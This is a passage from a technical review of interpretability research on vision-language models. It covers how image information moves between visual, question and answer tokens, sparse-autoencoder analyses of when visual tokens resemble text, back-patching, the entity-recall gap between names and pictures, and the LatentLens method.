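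But their questions may favour the indirect route. In three of the six categories the question includes the answer, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Image information only has to reach the word "wood" and mark it as correct for the final position to copy it. A question like "What is on the truck?" has no such word to mark. The detailed results fit this account. For questions about an object's attribute or category, most of what the final position took from the question came from the answer options. Hiding the right option lowered the probability of the answer, and hiding the wrong one raised it.

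### Descriptions of whole images

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied longer outputs. They asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for about 80 COCO photographs, and repeated the main tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4 listed the objects in the descriptions from before and after each knockout, and they scored the match by F1, which is high only if the new description keeps the original objects and adds few others. Even knockouts with hardly any effect scored about 0.8, because GPT-4's matching is imperfect.

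| Connections blocked in InternVL2-76B | F1 |
|---|---|
| Image to generated words, all layers | 0.4 |
| Image to the words of the prompt, all layers | 0 |
| Any of these, except in layers 20–40 | 0.75–0.81 |

When the generated words were cut off from the image, the model still mentioned a pigeon in one photograph but left out the bagel under it and a plastic spoon. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt's words hold a global description of the image, and that the model gets details directly from the visual tokens as it writes. They took 231 objects that the model no longer mentioned under this knockout and checked where its attention had been when it originally named them. In the middle layers, its attention peaked on the object or within one token of it in up to 73% of cases.

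They also measured how much image information the prompt positions hold on their own. After processing "describe the image", the model had to answer yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%, using only the stored states of those words. It scored 70% to 74% on scenes, artworks and celebrities, but 47% to 57% on the presence, number and colour of objects. Adding the 5% of visual tokens that had received the most attention raised the average over all ten kinds of question from 61.0% to 81.5%, close to the full model's 84.8%. This is good evidence that the prompt positions hold the gist of the image and little else.

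The F1 of 0 is harder to interpret. When the prompt's words could not attend to the image, InternVL2 replied that it had no access to visual content or repeated "I'm sorry", even though the generated words could still attend to every visual token. The knockout may have made the prompt look like one sent without an image, to which a refusal is the normal response. If so, the score is weak evidence of how much content could have passed directly from the visual tokens to the generated words.

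The length of the answer also affects how much a model depends on the direct route. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects. When it answered immediately, blocking the answer positions from the image didn't reduce accuracy, as long as the question's words had been able to attend to the image. When it reasoned step by step, the same block did reduce accuracy. The loss was smaller when the block started later, and was small if the model had already written 64 tokens. There was no loss when the prompt gave the objects' colours. The model evidently goes back to the image for details that the text doesn't yet contain, much as in Kaduri and colleagues' descriptions.

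### Whether the last visual tokens hold a summary

The last two rows of Neo and colleagues' table test an idea from Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Basu and colleagues studied LLaVA-7B with factual questions such as "Which city is this building located in?" Instead of blocking attention, they computed what each position j adds to position i in a layer:

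aᵢⱼ = Σ_heads Aᵢⱼ · hⱼ · W_V · W_O

Here A is the attention weight, h is the state at the sending position, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Basu and colleagues looked at what the phrase "this building" receives from the image. The largest contributions came in the first layer, from visual tokens 540 to 576, at the bottom of the picture. They suggested that these tokens may summarise the image information relevant to the question, but left testing this to others.

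Neo and colleagues stopped the last row of visual tokens from attending to the rest of the image, and performance stayed at 1.00 in every window of layers. They conclude that LLaVA doesn't need to summarize the image in that row, at least for identifying objects.

This knockout doesn't quite test what Basu and colleagues observed. Attention in the first layer reads the visual tokens as they come from the connector, before Vicuna has moved any information between them. If tokens 540 to 576 already hold a summary at that point, it must come from CLIP, so blocking attention inside Vicuna wouldn't remove it. The last row also contains only 24 tokens, while the range Basu and colleagues identified covers about a row and a half.

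Other evidence still counts against a summary. The causal mask prevents visual tokens from selecting what is relevant to the question that follows. The last visual tokens could still carry a general summary from CLIP, but that should have helped when Neo and colleagues replaced a small object's tokens at the input. Most answers failed even though the last visual tokens usually stayed intact. The strong contributions in the first layer may have a simpler cause, such as a tendency to attend to nearby positions, since the last visual tokens are closest to the question. It remains unclear whether a summary helps with factual questions about a famous building, which fills more of the picture. Replacing tokens 540 to 576 and asking Basu and colleagues' questions again would test this directly.

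### Why the studies disagree about the route

Window size doesn't explain the conflict between Neo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who used similar windows of ten and nine layers respectively. Zhang and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 15 on one category and never found an important direct route, although the two drops for the indirect route merged when the windows were larger. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), which used windows of three layers on a related problem, also reports that window size made little difference.

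The order of image and question can't be the reason either, since both studies put the image first. Word order within the question has some effect. In "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", the options come before the end of the question, so the causal mask keeps them from taking in information from the whole question. Hiding the correct option from the final position mattered much less for questions like this. The studies also used different measures, but Zhang and colleagues measured changes in probability, which are more sensitive than changes in the answer, so they should have been more likely to detect a direct route.

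The remaining factor is the task. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with patching, which leaves all connections open. They chose two images that call for different answers to the same question, such as a photograph and its mirror image. While the model processed the first image, they replaced the states of the question's words in every layer with those from the second. The answer should match the second image if the model uses the indirect route, and the first, whose visual tokens remain in place, if it uses the direct route.

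The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they blocked a route in all layers instead.

| Task | Images | Answers that followed the words | Image to final position blocked | Image to question blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object | photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
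| Relation between two objects | drawn shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation between two objects | photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of one object | drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position of one object | photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model used the direct route to name objects and the indirect route to judge relations. The route it used to determine an object's position depended on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered photograph the model must first find the object, and that it does so at the question's token positions.

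Listing the possible answers in the question shifted object naming towards the indirect route, but rewording the question without changing the task did not.

These results account for most of the disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object without giving options, and Salazar and colleagues reused those questions for the photographs. Zhang and colleagues asked about relations and positions, or offered a choice of answers. The evidence for naming objects in photographs is limited to 61 pairs of images, but the drawn shapes gave the same result, and the main findings also held in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5. However, patching puts the two routes in conflict and shows which one determines the answer, so the other route might still contribute when both carry the same information.

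### Why a knockout can miss a route

According to the patching results, Qwen3-VL relies on the direct route to name objects. Yet blocking that route in every layer did not reduce its accuracy. The direct route would have seemed unimportant from the knockout alone.

The hidden states of the question's words also encode the answer. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question words' states from a run with the real photograph. The model still named the object correctly in 81.9% of cases, and in 100% of cases for drawn shapes. This copy of the answer normally has little influence, but the model uses it when it can't get the answer directly from the image.

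If either of two routes is enough for the right answer, blocking only one leaves accuracy unchanged. Testing them one at a time can therefore make both look unnecessary, and only blocking them together shows that the answer depends on them. Redundancy across layers has the same effect, because information that can't cross in one window of layers may cross before or after it, and the residual stream keeps it available in the meantime.

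Information that leaks through unblocked tokens can also hide a route the model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues did not block the special tokens that mark the start and end of a message. These tokens may pick up image information and pass it on, which could explain why stopping the final position from attending to the question lowered scores by at most 1.6 points in any task. Osaka and colleagues therefore treat a loss of zero as evidence only about the blocked connection, not as a sign that the model ignores the information.

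Neo and colleagues did find a clear loss when they blocked the direct route, even though they hid only part of the image. LLaVA-1.5 may be less able than the newer Qwen3-VL to rely on the question's words instead. The scoring also differs. Salazar and colleagues required the right name to rank first only among 22 candidates, which is easier than ranking first in the whole vocabulary.

### Layer ranges

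The studies agree better about layers than about routes.

| Study | Model | Transfer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40 layers) | Image to question | 0–4 and around 10 |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B (32 layers) | Image to question | mainly the first |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B | Question to final position | 16–17 |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | Object to final position | 15–24 |
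| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Image to all text | 4–20 |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B (80 layers) | Image to all text | 20–40 |
| *Devils in Middle Layers* | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Attention from generated object names to image | 5–26 |

In LLaVA, image information reaches the question tokens in roughly the first third of the layers, and the information needed for the answer reaches the final position around the middle or somewhat later. These boundaries are approximate because a knockout spanning ten layers can't locate a transfer more precisely. The entries for Basu and colleagues and for *Devils in Middle Layers* are based on attention measurements, which don't show that the answer depends on the transfer.

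The direct reading in layers 15 to 24 overlaps with the layers where visual tokens begin to decode to fitting words. *Devils in Middle Layers* divides the process at about the same place. In layers 5 to 18, generated object names attend strongly to the image, but the logit lens detects little of the correct word in the attention output. In layers 19 to 26, it detects much more, though the information may again be present in earlier layers than the lens shows.

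Studies of newer models found similar patterns. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which processes video and sound, *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports large drops when the question can't attend to either input in the middle layers, and almost none when the final position can't. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) found that when a user asks several questions about one image, the words of earlier questions carry visual context forward and help the final position attend to the right object. It measured this attention in layers 12 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and in layers 35 to 51 of 64 in Qwen3-VL-32B. Developers trained all of these language models on images, so the routes could differ in LiMBeR or Frozen.

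Even within one model, the range of layers varies with the question. Osaka and colleagues cut off the question's words from the image at a chosen layer of Qwen2.5-VL-32B and all later layers. This reduced accuracy at counting objects in photographs only if the block began before about layer 24. The limit was about layer 44 for counting drawn objects of a given colour.

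## When visual tokens come to resemble text, and what the delay costs

Attention knockout shows in which layers image information moves to the text positions, but not whether the visual tokens resemble text by then. Using a tool that works at every layer of a frozen language model, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* that visual tokens begin to fit the model's text features about two thirds of the way through the model. Other researchers have asked what problems such a delay causes, for example whether a model that recognises a landmark too late fails to recall which country it is in.

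### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that approximates a state as the sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained the SAEs that Venhoff and colleagues used. For a state x, they compute

f(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

The first line gives one number for each *feature* in the dictionary. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a trained threshold and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The second line multiplies these directions by the features' numbers and adds them up, which gives x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

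loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero features)

The second term makes the SAE use few features for each state. It might represent the state of the word "dog" as 3 times an "animals" direction plus 2 times a "pets" direction. The smallest dictionaries have 16,384 features, and the public website Neuronpedia has a short description of each feature.

Lieberum and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer on the states of Gemma 2 as it processed billions of tokens of text. Training Gemma on images would also change its states for text, and the SAEs might no longer fit them. Freezing Gemma prevents this, so a poor fit at the visual positions has to come from the visual tokens.

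The remaining mismatch is that the SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, while Venhoff and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Lieberum and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. SAEs from the base model disturbed the instruction-tuned model's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on that model did, although they reconstructed its states less well. Venhoff and colleagues also ran the SAEs on text in their own system, which gives a baseline with the same mismatch.

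### Visual tokens in a frozen Gemma

Their system follows LiMBeR. A single matrix connects a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and 26 layers, and each image becomes 256 visual tokens. They trained the matrix on captions and then on the examples from LLaVA-1.5's second stage. The resulting system works, but not very well, scoring 39.6% on GQA and 72.6% on POPE, compared with 62.0% and 87% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

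At each layer, they took three measurements:

- *Reconstruction error*: the average of ‖v − SAE(v)‖² over all visual tokens v.
- *Active features*: the average share of the dictionary that a visual token activates. The paper calls this sparsity, but a higher value means a less sparse result.
- *Matching descriptions*: the share of images for which GPT-4o found that at least one of the three most active features had a description strongly matching something in the picture. The researchers first removed features that were active on more than 5% of the images.

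For the text baseline, they replaced each image with a sentence containing the information that the question asked for.

In the early layers, visual tokens had high error, many active features, and few matching descriptions. All three measures converged around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that layer and fully mapped onto them afterwards.

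Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with three image encoders and three language models, all frozen. The fit again came late in both the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. It never came in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so a late fit is not a general rule for frozen language models. In LLaMA, the error and the number of active features stayed high through all the layers, and few descriptions matched at any of them.

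A feature's description can also match the image when the feature is most active away from the object. For each matching feature, Kravets and colleagues found the visual token that activated it most and checked whether this token lay on the object. With CLIP and the smaller Gemma, the token lay on the object in only 20% of cases, even after extra training that made the tokens fit the dictionary. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, the figure was 93%. A match in Venhoff and colleagues' CLIP system thus shows that the prefix as a whole conveys "cat", but not that the tokens covering the cat do.

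### What else could raise the error

Visual tokens are usually much longer vectors than text tokens, and reconstruction error grows with the square of length. If an SAE gets the directions of two vectors equally wrong and one is ten times as long, the longer vector's error is a hundred times as large. Lieberum and colleagues scaled all of a layer's states by the same number during training, so their SAEs don't correct for the length of individual tokens.

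Greater length also raises the number of active features. Suppose four features each have a threshold of 1, and a text token gives them values of 2, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5 before JumpReLU. Only the first is active. A visual token that points in the same direction but is ten times as long gives 20, 3, 2 and −5 (ignoring the constant b_enc), so three features are active.

This could produce the pattern that Venhoff and colleagues found even if the content of the visual tokens never changed. In one of Shukor and Cord's LLaVA variants, visual tokens had larger norms than text tokens only in the early layers, so any effect of the norm difference would fade with depth in that model. Connectors rarely remove the difference. Li and colleagues found that the connectors in KimiVL and GLM-4.1V reduce the norms of visual tokens considerably, but some difference remained in every model they analysed.

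Vector length may also partly explain the poor fit in LLaMA-3.1-8B. When Krojer and colleagues trained connectors for the closely related LLaMA3-8B and for Qwen2-7B, some visual tokens had lengths above 100,000. The values in the longest tokens were about 100 times as large as those for OLMo-7B.

Venhoff and colleagues did not control for length. They could have rescaled the visual tokens before applying the SAE, or used the normalised error that Lieberum and colleagues report, which divides the SAE's error by the error from always guessing the average state.

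An SAE can also fail on inputs that are meaningful but unlike its training data. Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of texts, probably because they were trained mostly on English. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on a vision-language model's states, mostly from image captioning, and then replaced the model's states with the SAEs' reconstructions during a multiple-choice test. Replacing the states at the visual tokens lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing them at all tokens lowered it almost to chance. The paper suggests that the test's text differed too much from the training text. That text was still meaningful, so a poor fit is weak evidence of how much meaning a state has.

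Another complication is that each SAE was trained only on text states from its own layer. A visual token in layer 2 might resemble the state that a word reaches in layer 12, as Krojer and colleagues later reported for other models, but the layer 2 SAE would still reconstruct it badly.

The matching descriptions are better evidence, because making a vector longer mostly preserves the order of its strongest features, and an unfamiliar input has no obvious reason to activate features that match the picture. The rise in matches around layer 18 therefore suggests that the content takes a form closer to text there. A comparison with descriptions from the wrong images would have shown how many matches to expect by chance.

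### Training visual tokens to fit early

If a late fit makes a model worse, forcing an early one should improve it. Kravets and colleagues tried this by adding the reconstruction error to the usual loss:

loss = usual loss + average of ‖SAE(v) − v‖² over the first five layers

They again trained only the connector. The visual tokens then fitted the dictionary as well as text did from the first layer onwards. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma, about three times as many descriptions matched. The table shows accuracy in percent. (I-JEPA is another encoder trained only on images.)

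| Language model | Encoder | GQA, usual loss | GQA, both losses | POPE, usual loss | POPE, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | I-JEPA | 40.5 | 39.2 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6 | 44.2 | 83.1 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | I-JEPA | 44.9 | 42.4 | 78.7 | 77.8 |
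| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 | 44.5 | 76.3 | 79.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 | 51.6 | 76.6 | 84.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | I-JEPA | 39.6 | 44.5 | 75.6 | 77.7 |

Every Gemma score fell and every LLaMA score rose. (Gemma's results on two other benchmarks were mixed.) Making visual tokens fit early thus brought no improvement on these tests in the Gemma models, where they otherwise fit late. LLaMA, whose visual tokens otherwise never fit, did improve, but the added loss also penalises long vectors, so the gain may have come simply from shorter visual tokens.

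Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the features. They added the direction of a new object, such as "dog", to the visual tokens covering a cat, and a language model judged the resulting description. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma, 59 of 100 replacements succeeded without changing the rest of the scene, compared with only 3 when the connector was trained in the usual way. This is good evidence that the specially trained visual tokens work through text features, but weaker evidence that ordinary ones don't, because the researchers added a vector of the same length in both cases, which changes the direction of a long visual token much less than that of a short one.

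### Copying late states into early layers

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced *back-patching*, another way to test how a delay affects a model's answers, in text-only models. To answer "Who is the mother of the inventor of the transistor?", a model has to identify the inventor before it can look up the mother. If it identifies the inventor only in a late layer, it may have already passed the layers that store the second fact. Back-patching copies states from later layers into earlier ones, and this often produced the right answer.

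Nikankin and colleagues applied this procedure to visual tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. In these models, visual tokens became similar to the matching text only after much of their information had already moved to the question tokens. In a first run, they save the states of all visual tokens in a window of one, three or five late layers. In a second run, they insert these states into an equally wide window of earlier layers, so the visual tokens go through the intervening layers again from a more text-like state.

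Back-patching raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points on five tasks, including counting objects. This closed about 32% of the gap between the picture and text versions of each task. On 3,000 VQAv2 questions, the gain was 3.2 to 4.6 points.

The average depends heavily on one result, a gain of 17.8 points for Pixtral at judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. Without it, the average would be about 3.7. The researchers tried many pairs of windows and report the best pair for each model and task, which inflates the gains if they used the same questions to choose the windows and to measure the effect. The best source wasn't always late. For factual questions in Qwen2-VL-7B, it was layer 11 of 28, which is outside the range the paper describes searching.

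Back-patching also gives the visual tokens more computation, which might help whether or not they resemble text. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions of the tasks, where the tokens are text from the start. The gain was smaller than for pictures in about 79% of cases, but some of the text tasks left little room for improvement. Qwen2-VL-7B already scored 99.2% on arithmetic in text, compared with 67.6% on arithmetic in pictures.

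The researchers also repeated the back-patching up to ten times. After the first round, accuracy fell for all but one combination of model and task, so extra computation doesn't keep helping. They attribute the fall to states that become increasingly unlike what the layers normally receive. That mismatch could hide a benefit from extra computation, so the repetition doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

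Gains were smallest on factual questions, at 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 points for the three models. For Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3, the text control gained more than the picture version in over half of the settings.

### Recognising a glacier without recalling its country

The small gain is surprising because a delay seems most likely to matter for factual questions. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman et al.) found that accuracy dropped by up to 18% when a model saw a picture of a person or thing instead of reading its name. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey et al.) reports that relying on the picture halves a model's ability to recall facts.

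Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) propose a layer-based explanation in *Too Late to Recall*. Their example pairs a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier with a question about which country it is in.

When the prompt names the glacier, attention in the early layers combines the pieces of the name at one position, and the MLPs there add related facts, including "Argentina", to the residual stream. In the middle and late layers, attention carries "Argentina" to the final position, where the model produces the answer.

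With the picture, no position contains the glacier's name. LLaVA identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, after the early MLPs that would have added "Argentina" have already run. Later MLPs have different weights and may not store the same fact, and the model can't return to the earlier ones while producing that word. It therefore names the wrong country, although it can name the glacier if asked.

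To measure the gap, Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models with language models that received the name as text. They first asked each vision-language model to identify what the picture showed, discarded the question if the model was wrong, and continued until each model had 1,000 valid questions. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of them, with and without an instruction to reason before answering.

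| Vision-language model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

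In this test, which discards unrecognised pictures, Gemma-3-12B has no gap between names and pictures. In Nikankin and colleagues' test, which kept them, it scored 80.7% with names and 66.5% with pictures. The questions also differ, but some of that gap probably comes from failures to recognise the picture.

For the LLaVA and Pixtral models, the "Name" columns come from the original language model, before any training on images. The gap between names and pictures could therefore include facts that the model lost during that training. Asking the trained model the same question with the name in text would have shown how much of the gap came from forgetting. Forgetting is unlikely to explain all of it, because Cohen et al. and Ashok et al. also found a gap when they compared names with pictures. The paper also lists the wrong original model for LLaVA-1.5, which builds on Vicuna, not Llama-2-chat.

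### Evidence that recognition comes too late

Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or the visual tokens and used gradients to estimate each layer's contribution. When the prompt gave the name, two places mattered: the early layers at the name and the middle to late layers at the final position. With pictures, the same two places mattered in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, but only the second mattered in the LLaVA models. The models had answered all these questions correctly, so LLaVA must have another way of reaching some facts.

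They also trained linear probes to identify which of 50 kinds of ImageNet object was in the picture. The probes did poorly until the middle to late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well throughout in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3. However, the probes used the average state of the question's words, not the visual tokens. The results therefore show when the object is identifiable from the question's words, which also depends on when attention transfers the information. The object could have been identifiable from the visual tokens earlier.

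For each of three LLaVA models, the most direct test used 100 questions that the original language model had answered correctly but LLaVA had not. The researchers saved the outputs of the early MLPs while the language model processed the name, then inserted them into LLaVA as it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when the outputs were inserted at a random position and 13% with back-patching.

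The 35% shows that LLaVA can use these outputs, but it doesn't prove that late recognition caused the errors. The outputs probably already contain the fact, so inserting them partly gives LLaVA the answer. The researchers also chose the position by estimating where the insertion would most favour the language model's answer, which was always correct. This gives the method an advantage over random positions.

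Back-patching takes visual tokens from later layers, where LLaVA has supposedly recognised the glacier, and runs them through the early layers again. If the explanation were complete, this should have helped more. The effect may be weak partly because the recognition happens at the question's words, which back-patching leaves unchanged. Nikankin and colleagues likewise suggest that the question positions may need more processing.

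*Too Late to Recall* describes a different explanation from Cohen and colleagues. They found that visual tokens stop influencing LLaVA-1.5-7B after the middle layers and suggest that too few layers then remain to recall the fact. If they are right, extra layers at the end would help, but not if the facts are only in the early MLPs.

Reasoning in words avoids both problems, because once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name goes through every layer as text. Telling the models to reason reduced the gap from 16 points to 8 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and nearly or fully closed it for the two Pixtral models. It did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B, and LLaVA-MORE gained no more than its language model did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to recognise objects early and had almost no gap to begin with, yet it gained 15 points, so reasoning must also help for other reasons.

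Shanbhag and colleagues dispute that visual tokens need more processing. They argue that the vision encoder has already formed the content, and that the language model builds the text first and retrieves the image information late. In PaliGemma, they replaced eight visual tokens per image with the embeddings of similar caption words, and the model attended more to those positions. They infer that the model normally attends less to visual tokens because these tokens need little further processing. But a language model may attend more to word embeddings simply because it was trained on them. The study also used only 100 to 200 images.

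*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) supports part of this view. It replaced the outputs of computations at the visual positions with averages. Doing this in many of the early and late layers often had little effect on accuracy, but extending it to the middle layers reduced accuracy much more. The early layers thus seem to do little essential work on visual tokens, which fits both Shanbhag and colleagues' account and the claim that pictures do not engage the early MLPs. The importance of the middle layers is harder to reconcile with the idea that visual tokens arrive fully processed.

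The two SAE studies used frozen language models, but the three models that Nikankin and colleagues back-patched had all been trained on images, as had the language models inside LLaVA. Nobody has run the glacier test on a system like the frozen Gemma, whose visual tokens fit text features only from about layer 18. Using a frozen model would also make the test cleaner, because the same weights would process both the name and the picture.

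## LatentLens and the comparison with words in context

Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, compares each visual token with contextual text vectors, the hidden states a language model computes for words in a sentence. They argue that neither the input embeddings (used by the embedding lens) nor the output matrix (used by the logit lens) is the natural comparison for visual tokens. By LatentLens's measure, most visual tokens in the 15 models they studied correspond to words that fit the image.

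### How LatentLens finds a description

The method needs a language model and a large set of sentences. Krojer and colleagues used 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described parts of photographs. LatentLens then works in four steps:

1. Run every caption through the language model without an image.
2. Store the states of the caption's tokens at eight layers. In a model with 32 layers, these are layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 30 and 31.
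3. Take the state h of a visual token at any layer and compute cos(h, r) for every stored vector r.
4. Return the captions that contain the five closest vectors, with the matching word marked in each.

The closest vector can come from a different layer than the visual token. To save memory, the researchers kept at most 20 vectors per layer for each vocabulary entry. The captions contained 26,862 different entries, so the collection has at most about 4.3 million vectors. Building it took 13 hours for each language model, and searching it takes 29 milliseconds per image.

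In the researchers' main example, a visual token covers part of a tall building, and the closest match is the word "stories" in a caption containing "building with many stories". The embedding table has only one row for "stories", which has to serve for both tales and floors. In the caption, attention has added information from "building with many" to the position of "stories", so its state can represent floors. (Because of the causal mask, only the words before "stories" can contribute.)

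In a toy example of the effect, three numbers stand for tales, floors and buildings, and the visual token is (0, 0.6, 0.8).

| Text vector | Value | Cosine with the visual token |
|---|---|---|
| "stories" in the embedding table | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.36 |
| "stories" after "a book of" | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.15 |
| "stories" after "building with many" | (0.1, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 |

Whole captions can also be more informative than single words. Krojer and colleagues looked at 50 visual tokens with a fitting match and found that the words before the match improved the description in 64% of cases and were misleading in 8%.

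### Fifteen models and a GPT-5 judge

For a controlled comparison, the researchers paired three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. In each of the nine pairs, the researchers trained only the connector, a three-layer MLP, on detailed captions averaging 167 words. They also tested six existing models that had been trained much more extensively.

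For each model, they picked one patch from each of 100 images and applied all three lenses at nine layers. GPT-5 then received the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words that a lens had returned. It could accept a word for any of three reasons:

- *concrete*: the word names something visible in the box
- *abstract*: the word describes a related idea, activity or quality
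- *global*: the word names something elsewhere in the image

A visual token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of the five words.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. They agreed with GPT-5 in 84.4% of these, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

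The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%. They are good evidence that GPT-5 applies the criterion much as the researchers do, but they don't show that the criterion is strict.

### Results from the three lenses

On average across all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. The next table shows four of the nine pairs, including the three where the logit lens did worst. It also includes the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction to the logit lens.

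| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The older lenses' results varied much more between language models. With the embedding lens, 34% to 62% of tokens were interpretable in the OLMo pairs, but fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 pairs. The logit lens reached 60% to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo pairs, so it isn't always worse than LatentLens. If a study used only one language model, its conclusions about either older lens could therefore depend heavily on which model it used.

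Among the existing models, LatentLens scored 86% on Molmo-7B-D, 78% on Molmo-72B, between 55% and 62% on Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and only 33% to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The averages work out to about 58% for the six existing models and 75% for the nine frozen pairs. Visual tokens can evidently be interpretable in this sense even when the language model wasn't trained on images.

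Visual tokens can also be interpretable without an encoder trained on text. DINOv2's tokens were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, but its captions were much worse, averaging 4.4 out of 10 compared with 6.8 for the other two encoders. A high LatentLens score therefore doesn't guarantee that the prefix conveys enough for a good caption.

Replacing the MLP connector with a single matrix lowered the score for OLMo and CLIP by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for training on just the first sentence of each caption. The matrix result matters for LiMBeR because it shows that a linear map can place visual tokens near fitting contextual text vectors. On average, however, only 2.1 of the five nearest words were the same as with the MLP. Much of this difference is ordinary variation between training runs, since changing only the random starting point leaves just 2.5 the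 same.

### Visual tokens at the input and text from the middle layers

Krojer and colleagues also recorded which layer each matching text vector came from. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the text vectors nearest to visual tokens at the input came from layer 8, rather than from the first layers, where word vectors contain little context. From layer 8 onwards, visual tokens were closest to text from their own layer. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual tokens were in.

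The researchers call this the *Mid-Layer Leap* and also found it in all six existing models, although in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap was only to layer 4. They suggest that the vision encoder and connector produce tokens that already contain context, much as a word's representation does after several layers of the language model. This would help explain why a frozen language model can use visual tokens readily.

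The exact layers are uncertain because the collection has no vectors between layers 8 and 16. A more serious problem is that text vectors from the same layer tend to share a large common component. If visual tokens contain some of layer 16's common component, they will be closest to text from layer 16 whatever part of the image they represent. The constant match in Qwen2 fits this explanation, but it also fits the earlier finding that visual tokens change slowly.

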